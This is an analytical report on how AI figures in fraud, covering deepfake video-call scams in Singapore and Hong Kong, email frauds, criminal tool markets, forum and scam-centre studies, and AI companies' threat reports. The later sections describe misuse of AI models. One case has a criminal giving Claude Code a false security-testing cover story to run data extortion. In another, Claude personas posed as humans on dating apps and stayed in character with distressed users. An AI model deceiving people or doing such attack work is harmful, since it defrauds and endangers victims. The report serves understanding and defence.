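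The director joined a Zoom call with deepfakes of the chief executive and others. The next day he sent just over $499,000 to another company's account in Singapore. The criminals controlled the account and moved almost all of the money to Hong Kong. When they asked for another $1.4 million on 27 March, the director realised that something was wrong and alerted the company's bank, HSBC. By the following day, police in Singapore and Hong Kong had secured all the money he had sent.

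The police said in their release that the criminals used deepfake technology, but did not explain how investigators established this. The Singapore Police Force (2025) had published a joint advisory on scams involving digitally manipulated audio and video 12 days before the first message. Investigators were therefore already alert to deepfakes, which may have helped them recognise one or made them quicker to assume one was used.

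The evidence is much better for the 2026 fraud against a Singapore businessman, because police obtained footage of the fake meeting. The criminals posed as government officials rather than the victim's superiors, but their method was otherwise similar to the one used on the finance director.

According to the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Scams Involving The Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), the victim received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from the Secretary to the Cabinet, inviting him to a meeting with Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. He also received an email requesting urgent funding connected with the situation in the Strait of Hormuz, along with a forged letter of guarantee promising that the government would repay him within 15 business days. He signed a non-disclosure agreement.

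The Zoom conference appeared to include Singapore's president and prime minister, Canada's foreign minister and representatives of the investment company BlackRock. After a briefing on the strait, a deepfake of Wong acknowledged the victim's attendance in closing remarks. Someone posing as a lawyer later persuaded him to pay. He sent at least S$4.9 million in several transfers, or $3.8 million according to *Southeast Asia's scammers' new disguise?* (Beltran, 2026). On 14 May, he became suspicious and contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet.

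In the Singapore Police Force's *Footage From Zoom Video Conference Involving Impersonation Of Senior Government Officials* (2026), police describe three signs of a deepfake:

- The speech did not match the speakers' lips.
- All of the speech came through one Zoom account instead of the participants' own accounts.
- The background was distorted, and the Zoom logo was partly hidden in a way that didn't fit the foreground.

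The first two signs show that someone had dubbed new speech over existing video, which an actor and ordinary editing software could do. The third is stronger evidence of AI. The criminals also seem to have made Wong's closing remarks specifically for this fraud, since the remarks acknowledged the victim. Police say that the criminals used deepfake technology for "some portions" of the conference, so much of it may have been ordinary video with fake audio.

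Police had already warned the public about this type of scam on 6 May. On 9 May they arrested and charged three people over suspected SIM card offences linked to earlier cases. The public can learn little about the deepfakes from those arrests, because a SIM card supplier need not know who made the video or how.

### A $36.3 million call

Police have not mentioned AI in the case that comes closest to Interpol's description. On 9 April 2026, the chief executive of a Singapore company received a WhatsApp call from someone posing as the chairman of its headquarters. The caller told him to take charge of an acquisition, and he asked his chief financial officer to arrange the money, so both executives were relying on the same call. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Operation Frontier+ III* (2026), the company sent $36.3 million to two local bank accounts between 13 and 17 April. (The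 two amounts that police give for the company's Singapore and Luxembourg businesses add up to $36.8 million.)

The chief executive discovered the fraud on 17 April, when he checked the acquisition with the real chairman. By then the criminals had sent about $26.5 million to Hong Kong. Police seized about 57 per cent of the total: the $9.7 million still in Singapore and more than $11.1 million from bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets in Hong Kong. They arrested two people for helping to open a company account that received the money.

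The very large payment followed what seems to have been a live call, as in Interpol's claim. The caller may have cloned the chairman's voice, but a good mimic could also have fooled the chief executive. If the chief executive rarely spoke to the chairman, even a confident stranger might have succeeded. Investigators may never find out which it was unless someone recorded the call.

Fintech News Singapore nevertheless covers this case alongside the deepfake of the prime minister and writes that scammers are "increasingly blending AI tools with traditional social engineering". It also includes the $6.6 million email fraud, though police don't mention AI in that case either. Readers could easily conclude that all three cases involved deepfakes.

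### The $42.3 million email

The largest loss in the table came from an email scam in Singapore. On 15 July 2024, an employee of a commodity firm there received an email that seemed to come from a supplier, asking the firm to pay for goods through a new bank account in Timor-Leste. The sender's address matched the supplier's except that an "l" had replaced an "i". The employee sent $42.3 million on 19 July, and the firm learned of the fraud four days later, when the real supplier said it had not been paid.

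The firm got nearly all of the money back. Singapore police contacted Timor-Leste directly and through Interpol's stop-payment system, and by 24 July the authorities there had found and frozen $39 million. According to the Singapore Police Force's *International Cooperation Leading To The Biggest Recovery Of Over Usd 40 Million* (2024), they later recovered over $2 million more and arrested seven people. Interpol cites the case as an example of successful cooperation in the same chapter as its claim about cloned voices.

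The firm sent more money in this one fraud than the victims of all four deepfake frauds combined, who sent about $30 million. A simple email was enough because the firm seems to have been expecting to pay a bill of that size, so the criminals only had to redirect the payment. Criminals who pose as an executive have to invent a reason for an unusual transfer and make an employee believe it. A convincing video call is most useful for that, and a deepfake would add much less to a fraud based on a real invoice.

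In April 2026, another commodity firm in Singapore sent $6.6 million to an account in Oman after criminals used the same trick, swapping two letters in a supplier's email address. The real supplier told the firm the next day that its bank details had not changed, and the authorities recovered all the money.

These cases show that criminals can steal tens of millions without a deepfake, but they don't show that emails generally bring in more than faked calls. Police choose which cases to publicise, and they favour large sums, unusual methods and successful recoveries. Their accounts rarely include attempts that failed because an employee became suspicious and refused to pay, although these also take criminals time and money. Criminals may also keep much less than the victim sends. Those behind the Timor-Leste email kept at most about $2 million of the $42.3 million, while no recovery is reported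 in the Arup case.

The cases also don't establish whether AI increased what the criminals took. The best hint that it did comes from Arup, where the employee had doubts at first but made the transfers after the video conference. The faked faces may well have persuaded the employee. But the chief executive who received the chairman's call arranged a larger payment without seeing anyone's face. To measure the effect of deepfakes, researchers would need to compare how often employees pay after a message alone and after a message and a faked call, in otherwise similar frauds, and police releases don't contain that information.

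### How often police record deepfake fraud

Hong Kong police have kept separate figures on deepfake fraud since 2023, which give a rough idea of how common these cases are. They had received only three cases by the end of May 2024, according to the Hong Kong Government. Two were the video conferences described above. In the third, a group allegedly used face-swapping software to apply for loans under stolen identities. That case involved just HK$200,000 and was the only one police had solved, with nine arrests.

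Police had also found, or received reports of, 21 deepfake videos impersonating officials or celebrities. They had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

The government gave these figures to a legislator who had asked about a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2024. Police received one case in that quarter. The study must have counted something else, perhaps fake faces that companies detected during online identity checks.

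Two years later, police recorded even fewer cases, registering 11,565 technology crimes between January and May 2026 but no deepfake-related scams, according to a paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council (2026). Some victims may have failed to recognise a deepfake, and police may have recorded some cases as ordinary impersonation. Even so, frauds as large and elaborate as Arup's were probably not common in Hong Kong during those months, since a company that loses millions after a video call has a strong reason to investigate who was on it.

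The figures are less informative about cloned voices in short messages, which are harder to recognise and may involve smaller sums. In July 2026, Hong Kong police received 150 reports in two weeks of scams linked to hijacked WhatsApp accounts, with losses of more than HK$26 million. One man received an urgent voice message, apparently from his father, asking him to send HK$1 million to a friend. These details come from an article in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, 허 (2026), *"아빠 목소리였는데"…홍콩서 가족 AI 음성 복제 사기 기승, 2주 만에 47억원 피해*. Its headline attributes the whole HK$26 million to cloned voices of relatives, but the police total covers scams linked to hijacked accounts, where a message from a relative's real account is persuasive even without a familiar voice. The article does not give the number that involved a cloned voice.

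The amount the man lost is also uncertain. TechRadar's *'Do not blindly trust voice messages'*, which appears to describe the same case, gives it as $1.27 million. HK$1 million is worth about $127,000, so TechRadar probably misplaced a decimal point.

### AI images in fake kidnappings and sextortion

Criminals also use AI images in fake kidnappings and in sextortion. Sextortion no longer requires a real sexual image, so anyone with photographs online can become a target. Interpol reports a rise in both crimes but describes no individual case. Its newer report on Asia and the South Pacific also lists the use of deepfakes for sexual exploitation, blackmail or coercion as a regional trend, according to The Hacker News (2026). In October 2026, Interpol (2026) launched a campaign warning that deepfake crime, once mainly a threat to public figures, increasingly targets private citizens. Official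 crime figures are of little use in measuring this. In reply to a legislator's question about AI-generated content, the Hong Kong Government said that police had received 2,143 blackmail cases between January 2025 and May 2026, but that total covers blackmail of every kind.

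## Criminal markets and the skill needed to commit fraud

The criminals who faked video conferences in Hong Kong and Singapore had to write convincing messages, prepare video, open company bank accounts and move money abroad within days. According to Interpol, offenders can now do much of this without the skills it once required. In its chapter on Asia and the Pacific, Interpol says that fraud-as-a-service platforms, built on generative AI, let "low-skill actors" run professional-grade business email compromise with minimal effort. It says much the same about criminals with little technical ability in its chapter on Africa.

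Interpol combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that offenders can buy or rent what they can't make. This was true long before ChatGPT, and a criminal who rents a fake bank website doesn't need to know web design, whether a person or an AI model built the site. The second is that AI now does work that used to take a skilled person. For example, a criminal can get a chatbot to write fluent Spanish without going to a marketplace.

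Interpol bases its claim about low-skill offenders on what AI and rented tools can do, and gives no figures on how many unskilled people have taken up fraud. Its profile of fraud offenders, based on data from member countries, describes them as skilled, adaptable and highly organised. Its example is a South American group that moved victims' phone numbers to its own devices to intercept bank codes, forged fingerprints with laser equipment and used shopkeepers to turn stolen credit into cash. Interpol mentions neither AI nor rented tools in that case. The profile doesn't disprove the claim about low-skill offenders, since police probably learn most about the groups large enough to investigate.

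### Buying instead of building

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime came to need less skill. In the 1980s and early 1990s, a few fairly skilled people built their own tools. Beginners later used tools that others had written, often without understanding them. Those tools were hard to set up, so sellers began to offer help, and eventually found it more profitable to run the tools themselves and charge for the service. By the 2010s, a customer could order an attack on a website without knowing how the attack worked.

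Fraud has a similar supply chain. The table lists the goods and services that Burns Koven of Chainalysis described to the US Senate, along with those described by Interpol and former scam-centre workers. The last column is an assessment of where generative AI could make a difference.

| What a fraud needs | What sellers offer | What generative AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| People to contact | Lists of names and phone numbers, stolen personal data | Sorting targets, but not obtaining the data |
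| A fake site | Website templates, web hosting, copies of trading platforms | New text and code for templates |
| Social media accounts | Accounts in bulk, identity documents for opening more | Profile pictures and posts |
| A face or voice | Face-swapping and voice-cloning software | The product itself |
| Conversation | Scripts, mass-texting tools, chatbots, translation | Writing and translating replies |
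| A way to cash out | Networks that launder money for a fee | Forged documents, but not bank accounts |

Only the face and voice tools depend on AI. AI could make most of the other existing tools cheaper or better, and the benefit may go to the seller. If the maker of a fake trading platform uses AI to write the code, the buyer needs the same skill as before.

These products can be very cheap. A Chinese man held by traffickers in a scam centre in Sihanoukville, Cambodia, told researchers that his team leader said an ordinary shopping site sold copies of an investment website for a little over $200. The price included the source code and versions for phones and tablets. This account is second-hand, but it fits Interpol's view that fraud has low start-up costs. It also suggests that the need to build a website was not keeping people out of investment fraud.

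The buyer still has to combine the parts, find victims and get the money out. Interpol reports that some scam centres in Southeast Asia buy phishing kits from networks in Eastern Europe and use networks in South Asia to launder the proceeds. An offender needs contacts and some trust to arrange this, even if each supplier does its part well.

### Lighthouse, Huione and Xinbi

Lighthouse sells ready-made tools that let criminals carry out much of a fraud without any obvious help from AI. Burns Koven describes it as a Chinese-language seller on Telegram that takes cryptocurrency for "phishing for dummies": hundreds of templates for fake websites, tools for setting up web addresses, and features for avoiding detection. A Chinese group called the Smishing Triad used it to send Americans texts about unpaid road tolls, posing as the toll-payment system E-ZPass.

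According to Burns Koven, in 20 days criminals used Lighthouse to create about 200,000 fraudulent websites and attract "well over 1,000,000 potential victims" in at least 121 countries. A potential victim may be someone who opened a page and entered nothing, and Burns Koven doesn't say how much money the sites brought in. The number of sites may be high partly because criminals have to keep replacing those that browsers and hosting companies block.

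Reports differ on who was behind the toll texts. In the Fortune article *Mass texts and EZ-Pass phishing*, based partly on an interview with Burns Koven, Garcia (2026) traces them to a Chinese-speaking group called Darcula. Both accounts could be right, since several groups can run the same fraud with different software. When many customers use similar templates, the fake site alone is little evidence of who operates it.

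Lighthouse clearly reduces the technical skill that a phishing campaign requires, but its customers aren't necessarily beginners. Phishing kits also save experienced groups a lot of work. In the Chainalysis data discussed earlier, scam operations that bought phishing kits took in hundreds of times as much as regular ones, which suggests that the buyers were large organisations.

Sellers find customers through marketplaces. The largest of these in recent years, Huione Guarantee and Xinbi, are "guarantee" services, which advertise sellers and hold a buyer's payment until the seller delivers, so neither side has to trust the other. Ratings and reviews help buyers choose. According to Burns Koven, sellers on these platforms barely disguise what they offer, which includes lists of potential victims, software for altering faces, social media accounts, web hosting, passports and visas, and money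 laundering. The marketplaces don't control the laundering itself.

The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network named Huione Group a primary money laundering concern, which cut it off from the US financial system, and Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts. Burns Koven told the Senate in January 2026 that these actions had effectively shut down the marketplace. Its sellers could easily move elsewhere because they already advertised on several platforms and had built up reputations of their own. She described no similar closure of Xinbi and said many other guarantee services continued to operate freely.

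If a marketplace closes but its sellers keep operating, a would-be fraudster can still rent the same software from them instead of needing the skill to build it. However, Burns Koven bases her account on sellers' continued activity and advertising, and gives no figures for their sales before and after the closure. Some customers, especially new ones without contacts, may have found it harder to tell a real seller from a fraudulent one. Chainalysis also has a commercial interest, since it sells the tracing services that she recommends governments use more, though the sellers' move reflects poorly on past efforts against them.

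### "Synthetic identity kits" and ten seconds of audio

Interpol's most specific statements about AI products are that "synthetic identity kits" are affordable and that voices cloned from ten seconds of audio let attackers get past authentication systems.

Interpol's only cited source for these statements is Group-IB's press release of 20 January 2026, "Weaponised AI Is Powering the Fifth Wave of Cybercrime". Group-IB sells security services, including fraud protection, so it benefits when companies worry about such tools. Its statements may still be right, and security companies often see criminal markets that academics don't. But Interpol presents the statements as established facts and gives no police case that confirms them. In its key findings, Interpol also says the applications can clone "voices and faces" from seconds of audio or video, but the supporting chapter gives a length only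 for audio.

Other sources support the existence of such a market. Burns Koven of Chainalysis, which is also a security vendor, lists deepfake and voice-cloning technology among the goods that Chinese-language sellers offer. Hughes and colleagues, who are university researchers and therefore more independent, found forum users discussing deepfakes as a way to pass identity checks when opening accounts. One user claimed to clone voices in real time, and described sending voice messages to customers who believed they were talking to a real woman and occasionally making a deepfake video call when they asked for proof. The account may be partly boasting, but it plausibly shows how a small operator would use these tools.

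None of this confirms the ten-second figure or shows how often a clone passes a bank's checks. The length of recording needed is also a poor measure of the skill required. An offender has to find a usable recording, know what the person would say and give the victim a reason to pay, and needing less audio helps only with the first. If software needed a minute of audio instead of ten seconds, executives who speak in public would be just as exposed, while people with few recordings online would be somewhat safer.

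### How forum users write about AI

Researchers can test the claim about skill by reading what offenders write to one another. Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads, started between November 2022 and December 2025, that contained words related to AI. Many of these threads had little to do with AI, because the search words included "model" and "prompt". Two researchers analysed 3,203 of the threads closely, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

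They found little sign that AI was turning beginners into capable cybercriminals. Most users who benefited from AI when writing software already knew how to program. They could divide a job into steps, notice when AI's answer was wrong and fix it. Beginners often couldn't do this, and were better served by the ready-made scripts they could already buy.

Criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which sellers promote as free of safety restrictions, attracted much more curiosity than use. Forum members asked for free access and speculated about the future, but the researchers found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with these tools. People claiming to have developed one such chatbot eventually wrote that it was just an unrestricted version of ChatGPT and that anyone could get similar results elsewhere. Interest in these chatbots has fallen since early 2024, as users have turned to mainstream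 models.

AI made more of a difference in schemes that were already automated and earned little per attempt. Users used it to generate articles for websites that exist only to carry advertising, run social media bots, and write e-books to sell. In romance scams and paid sexual chats with a fake persona, they used it to keep up more conversations at once, produce better pictures and messages for a few valuable targets, and pass identity checks. Most still described a lot of manual work, such as editing the text and timing posts to avoid detection.

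Forum users also said that when many people can produce the same material, they compete for the same victims, who become more suspicious. Some romance scammers complained that men who might once have paid them now talk to chatbots instead. Others advised charging more for conversations with a real person. If AI lowers the barrier to entry, it can therefore increase total fraud while reducing what the average fraudster earns. The 4.5 figure can't show this, because it compares operations in a single year.

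The researchers extended their data to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. By then, AI coding assistants, especially Anthropic's Claude, had become common on the forums, as they had in ordinary software companies. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. A typical thread came from someone who had finished a project with AI but couldn't make money from it. Other users were selling fake access to Claude, cheating some of the people who hoped to profit from AI. The number of threads containing the search words had nearly doubled in seven months, to 175,290. This may reflect growing interest in AI, wider data collection or both.

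In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to a stage of fraud, then searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of chatbots, deepfake tools and criminal models.

| Stage | Posts and comments | Mentioning AI | Share |
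|---|---|---|---|
| Technical tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Obtaining card and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Forged identities | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Carrying out fraud against banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

Mentions of AI became about 20 times as frequent after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but they remained rare, and 62 per cent of them came from a single community about hacking. The communities about banks and laundering had 3 and 5 mentions, compared with about 19 and 33 at the forum's average rate, so their small size alone doesn't explain the low numbers. Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that their findings only partly support the common view that AI lowers the barriers to cybercrime.

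The keyword search misses users who write "the bot" or post AI-written messages. The method also sorts posts by community, so laundering advice posted in the general fraud community counts as fraud methods. The researchers deliberately left out the official channels of marketplaces, where sellers would advertise AI products. The 30 mentions among forgers therefore show only that forgers on Dread rarely discuss AI, not that few people buy synthetic identities.

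Posts on Dread also show how specialised offenders are. About 72 per cent of the forum's 50,761 accounts posted about only one stage, and just 89 were active in all three of the later stages (identities, banks and laundering) as well as at least one earlier stage. This fits a market in which people buy what they can't do themselves. If AI were letting individuals run a whole fraud alone, the share of accounts active across many stages might rise after 2022, although people may post about stages they don't carry out. The researchers have the data to check this, but they report the figures for the whole period together.

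Posts about laundering drew the most replies of any stage, with a median of four comments. Sundriyal and colleagues suggest this may be because every case is different and mistakes can have serious consequences, though they can't rule out that a small community simply replies more. If laundering remains the hard part, cheaper messages and fake websites will help beginners less than Interpol implies, because beginners still have to collect the money without losing it or getting caught.

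Both studies rely on posts in places that anyone can join, and someone with a profitable method has a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that a useful innovation would normally produce guides, tools and services for sale, and that they found hardly any for the technical side of cybercrime. Their argument is reasonable for the forums they studied but weaker for fraud as a whole, because the market in AI tools that Burns Koven describes is on Chinese-language Telegram channels. Hughes and colleagues also write that their data offer little direct insight into how AI is used in corporate fraud, which they think more professional groups carry out.

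A lack of discussion on the forums is also hard to interpret. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, which they take as a possible sign that the methods worked and became routine. The same could happen with other uses of AI. But users at first shared successes with AI-written articles, and there was never a comparable period for hacking tools.

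### What AI does in scam centres

Interviews with scam-centre workers cover a part of the industry that is largely absent from forums. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025, mainly from centres in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so the sample isn't random. To protect the interviewees, they took detailed notes instead of making recordings.

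According to the interviews, managers had already made the work simple. New recruits, many with no experience, received a persona, a script and training in handling objections. One Malaysian survivor said workers could just copy and paste the dialogue. Workers first messaged large numbers of people and found out each target's age, job, family situation and investment experience. Managers dropped those with little money. Workers then spent weeks or months building trust with the rest, and handed each victim to a senior colleague when it was time to ask for an investment.

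In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff contacted people and built trust. The rest handled the investment stage, management, laundering and technology. Gressel and colleagues conclude that 87 per cent of scam labour is routine conversation that AI could easily take over.

That number describes how one division used its staff. It doesn't mean that AI has replaced 87 per cent of scam workers or could do so at every centre. Workers who spend most of the day on scripted chat may also answer unexpected calls, notice that a victim is becoming suspicious or decide when to hand the victim over, so AI could make these workers much faster without replacing them.

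Gressel and colleagues found that scam organisations already use language models widely but still rely on workers who each manage dozens of conversations at once. Some centres had teams working on deepfakes, translation with language models, and automating the first contact with victims. For the rare video calls, workers used deepfake software or had someone pose as the persona.

AI probably replaces skill most directly in translation, because it lets workers write in languages they don't speak. But Interpol reports growing demand for Spanish- and Portuguese-speaking workers in Southeast Asian scam centres, and traffickers have taken people there from South America. If AI translation were good enough for every purpose, the centres would have much less reason to recruit speakers of particular languages. They may want these speakers to make phone calls or check what the software writes, or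 managers may not have changed how they recruit yet.

Scam centres also don't fit the idea that AI opens fraud to people who previously lacked the ability, because managers had already solved that problem with scripts, training and force. AI offers them a way to get more conversations from each worker, or eventually to employ fewer workers. Their organisations already had buildings, money launderers and protection from local authorities. An operation with fewer people would be cheaper to run and harder for police to find, but managers have less incentive to change when coerced labour is cheap. The interviews describe how managers organised the work but not how much money AI saved or earned them.

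### Fraud that still depends on personal trust

The pyramid schemes that Interpol describes in Central and West Africa need almost no technical skill. The organisers recruit mainly students and unemployed people aged 16 to 25 with promises of jobs, foreign education or migration. The schemes grow because recruits bring in relatives and friends who trust them.

Interpol contrasts this model with the more technological scam centres of Southeast Asia. AI could help the organisers write better advertisements, but it would add little when a young man asks his cousin to join. The schemes show that fraud can be easy to enter without AI, or even a market in criminal tools. The same assessment reports that West African groups increasingly use deepfakes and automated phishing, so the schemes don't show that AI is unimportant elsewhere in Africa.

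Two senior Interpol officials have since described AI's effect more cautiously than the assessment does. In June 2026 Interpol's cybercrime director, Neal Jetton, said that AI was "not necessarily creating brand new crime types" but increasing the scale, scope and efficiency of existing ones, according to CNA's *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief* (2026). Bjørn Watne, Interpol's chief information security officer, told the broadcaster CNBC in Singapore on 1 October that AI mainly adds speed and scale to techniques criminals already use, according to the Thai news site RYT9 and the Ukrainian site Finance.ua. His examples were scammers targeting many people at once and using better translation and digital identities to seem genuine.

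These remarks are consistent with the claim that AI helps unskilled offenders, because AI can make an old technique available to new people. But speed and scale are most valuable to someone who already runs a working fraud, with victims to contact and a way to collect their money. If so, established groups would be the main beneficiaries so far, as the forum studies and scam-centre interviews also suggest.

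## What AI companies have reported about agents and fraud

In the scam centres and forums described so far, people ran the fraud and used AI for parts of it. But Interpol wrote in its March 2026 assessment that AI agents can now "autonomously plan and execute entire fraud schemes". According to Interpol, these agents study victims, collect passwords, break into computer systems, pick out valuable data, calculate the best ransom and write a frightening ransom note. Fraudsters don't normally demand ransoms. Interpol took the word "ransom" from the only example in its footnote, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025).

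### The case behind Interpol's warning

In its first case study, Anthropic describes a criminal who used Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, to steal organisations' data and threaten to publish it. At least 17 organisations may have been victims within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The demands in the ransom notes ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, though Anthropic writes in its summary that some exceeded $500,000.

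Interpol's list follows this case closely, and both documents contain the phrase "optimal ransom amounts based on financial analysis". The table compares Interpol's steps with Anthropic's account.

| Step in Interpol's list | What Claude did | What the criminal did |
|---|---|---|
| Studying victims | Scanned thousands of remote-access systems for weaknesses | Wrote rules for which targets to prefer |
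| Collecting passwords | Extracted logins from networks | Listed preferred methods |
| Breaking in | Mapped networks, advised on gaining wider access, wrote malware | Asked for malware that would pass as ordinary software |
| Picking out data | Sorted and analysed stolen records | Asked for certain kinds of data |
| Calculating the ransom | Worked out amounts from victims' finances | Not stated |
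| Writing the note | Wrote notes tailored to each victim | Not stated |

The criminal gave Claude a file of standing instructions, including a cover story about being hired to test companies' security. Anthropic says the file was only a guide and Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions. Elsewhere, it describes Claude's role in the break-ins as "operational support" and "guidance", which suggests that the criminal was closely involved. Anthropic does not say how often the criminal stepped in, and outsiders can't work it out from the conversations it prints, because those are simulations.

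Jacob Klein, who heads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. He also said in the interview that one person "with the assistance of agentic systems" could now do what once took a team. The published details fit the description of a person assisted by AI better than that of Claude running the whole operation.

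The case was data extortion, not fraud. Fraud requires deception, but the criminal had these organisations' data, so the threat was real. The cover story deceived Claude rather than the victims. Interpol's assessment covers sextortion, but the fraud types it describes do not include stealing a company's data and demanding a ransom.

Anthropic also doesn't report any payments, or say who would have negotiated with the victims or how the criminal planned to launder the money. The case is good evidence that an agent can do much of the technical work of a serious crime for one person and advise on how much to demand, but it doesn't show an agent committing fraud.

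### Scams in the same report

The same Anthropic report has a separate section on fraud. One criminal used Claude to sort data stolen from infected computers and build profiles of the victims. Another used it to maintain a shop that checked and resold stolen payment cards. A third case involved a chatbot for romance scammers, and a fourth involved a service selling synthetic identities. Anthropic groups these separate cases into an "end-to-end fraud supply chain", but it doesn't connect the people behind them.

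The romance-scam chatbot ran on Telegram and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It offered Claude for writing emotionally intelligent replies and other companies' models for improving profile pictures. A user could, for example, ask for a compliment to send to a potential victim. Some users may never have defrauded anyone, and Anthropic gives no figure for victims or losses.

In its entry on synthetic identities, Anthropic says that someone used Claude to help build a working service, but the details that follow repeat the entry on the stolen-card shop word for word. Anthropic doesn't say there who bought the identities or whether they passed any checks.

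The most detailed case of deception in the report involves North Korean workers who used false identities to get remote jobs at technology companies. They used Claude to invent careers, prepare for interviews, write code and understand colleagues' messages. About 80 per cent of their use of Claude appeared to be for jobs they already had. According to FBI assessments cited by Anthropic, such schemes earn North Korea hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that is their total income, not the amount AI added. The workers depended heavily on AI, but they asked for help one task at a time rather than having an agent run the scheme.

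### Scams reported since then

Later evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), and from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows their main scam cases. In each case, the company banned the accounts it had linked to the scammers.

| Case | Published | What AI did | What people did | Reported scale | Reported losses |
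|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake investment firms, Cambodia and Nigeria | OpenAI, October 2025 | Wrote and translated messages, invented experts | Ran the scams and sent the messages | Victims in several countries | None given |
| Fake dating agency, Cambodia | OpenAI, February 2026 | Made first contact, wrote and translated messages | Pressed targets to pay | Hundreds of targets at a time | Thousands of dollars a day, unverified |
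| Fake law firms, Cambodia | OpenAI, February 2026 | Translated messages, made false credentials | Posed as lawyers and demanded fees | At least six fake firms | Thousands of dollars per victim, unverified |
| Mixed scams, Cambodia | OpenAI, July 2026 | Created personas and forged documents, translated | Ran several kinds of scam at once | Hundreds of targets | Thousands of dollars for some victims, unverified |
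| Dating apps, China | Anthropic, September 2026 | Held conversations as thousands of fake people | Built the apps and made live video calls | At least 25,000 users in two weeks | None given |

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most scammers it had banned were fitting AI into methods they already used. One group with likely links to Cambodia invited people to WhatsApp groups where about six supposed investors were discussing their trades. The scammers had written the whole discussion and used ChatGPT to translate it from Chinese in one block. A scam centre in Myanmar also used ChatGPT to plan schedules and assign desks and dormitory places, which suggests that it still relied on human workers.

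The fake dating agency was the most automated of the OpenAI cases. Paid advertisements aimed at young Indonesian men led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to Telegram. There, staff and automated replies continued the conversation. A person using ChatGPT then acted as a "mentor" and pressed the target to pay for a series of tasks. The scammers themselves estimated how much they could take from each target in a final demand, a calculation that corresponds to setting a ransom, and ChatGPT put these amounts into daily reports.

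OpenAI says the network was "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but in its assessment of the damage it says only that the scammers' own messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time. The scale of the operation is uncertain because scam centre staff may exaggerate their results to please a manager.

The scammers in OpenAI's July 2026 case were still managing a large workforce. They used ChatGPT to translate discussions about work permits and kept records of workers' debts, salary deductions and fines. OpenAI also saw references to detention and escape attempts.

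People who worked in scam centres give similar accounts. In *ChatGPT Was Used 'to Help Scammers Do Their Thing'* (2025), a Reuters investigation republished by Insurance Journal, two Burmese men described using ChatGPT in scam compounds, one of them after being forced to work there in 2022. A third man, Okindo, said that bosses at the KK Park compound beat workers who missed their targets and shocked them with electric batons. These accounts are independent of what AI companies could detect or chose to publish, and they also describe people running the scams with AI as one of their tools.

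### The dating apps

The Chinese dating apps come closest to the kind of fraud Interpol describes. According to Anthropic, an app studio used Claude to build more than 20 apps and to play the people users met on them, while advertising that everyone on the apps was human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins they bought in the app.

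The studio instructed the personas never to admit being automated, to avoid requests for photos or video calls, and to follow a fixed series of stages in each conversation. Other software generated fake likes and profile visits, and tracked which users were becoming suspicious. Claude stayed in character even in some conversations where users revealed a serious illness or acute distress.

The studio also hired real people for about a quarter of the profiles. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Another AI model offered these workers three replies to choose from, so they didn't have to write much.

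Claude sent about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks, or roughly 169,000 a day. A worker who sent one message every 30 seconds for 12 hours would send 1,440 a day, so the studio would have needed about 117 such workers to match it. That is a large saving in labour, but human workers could also reach this scale. The scam-centre division in Myanmar described earlier had roughly 260 people doing similar work.

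Some users probably matched only with AI personas and bought coins without ever talking to a person, so software handled the contact, the persuasion and the payment. But people had designed the scheme, written the personas' instructions and set up the payment system, and Claude supplied only the conversation. None of these company reports documents a fraud in which an AI agent contacted victims, persuaded them and collected their money without human involvement.

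Anthropic doesn't say how much the studio earned. The number of people reached is weak evidence of how profitable the apps were, because users who buy small amounts of messaging credit may lose far less than victims of romance baiting.

### Agents are further ahead in hacking

AI agents do more of the work in hacking than in scams. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. In one theft, they copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all the work. In other cases, groups of agents searched networks and stole data for hours or days with little supervision. These cases make Interpol's list of hacking steps more convincing than it was at publication, although the list still doesn't describe fraud.

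Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) also describes hackers moving to agents that carry out multi-step tasks. One example is Android malware that sends a description of the screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns instructions for where to tap or swipe. Criminals could perhaps use something similar to operate a victim's banking app, but Google does not report that this malware stole any money. Google says criminals and spies still use language models mostly for research and solving technical problems.

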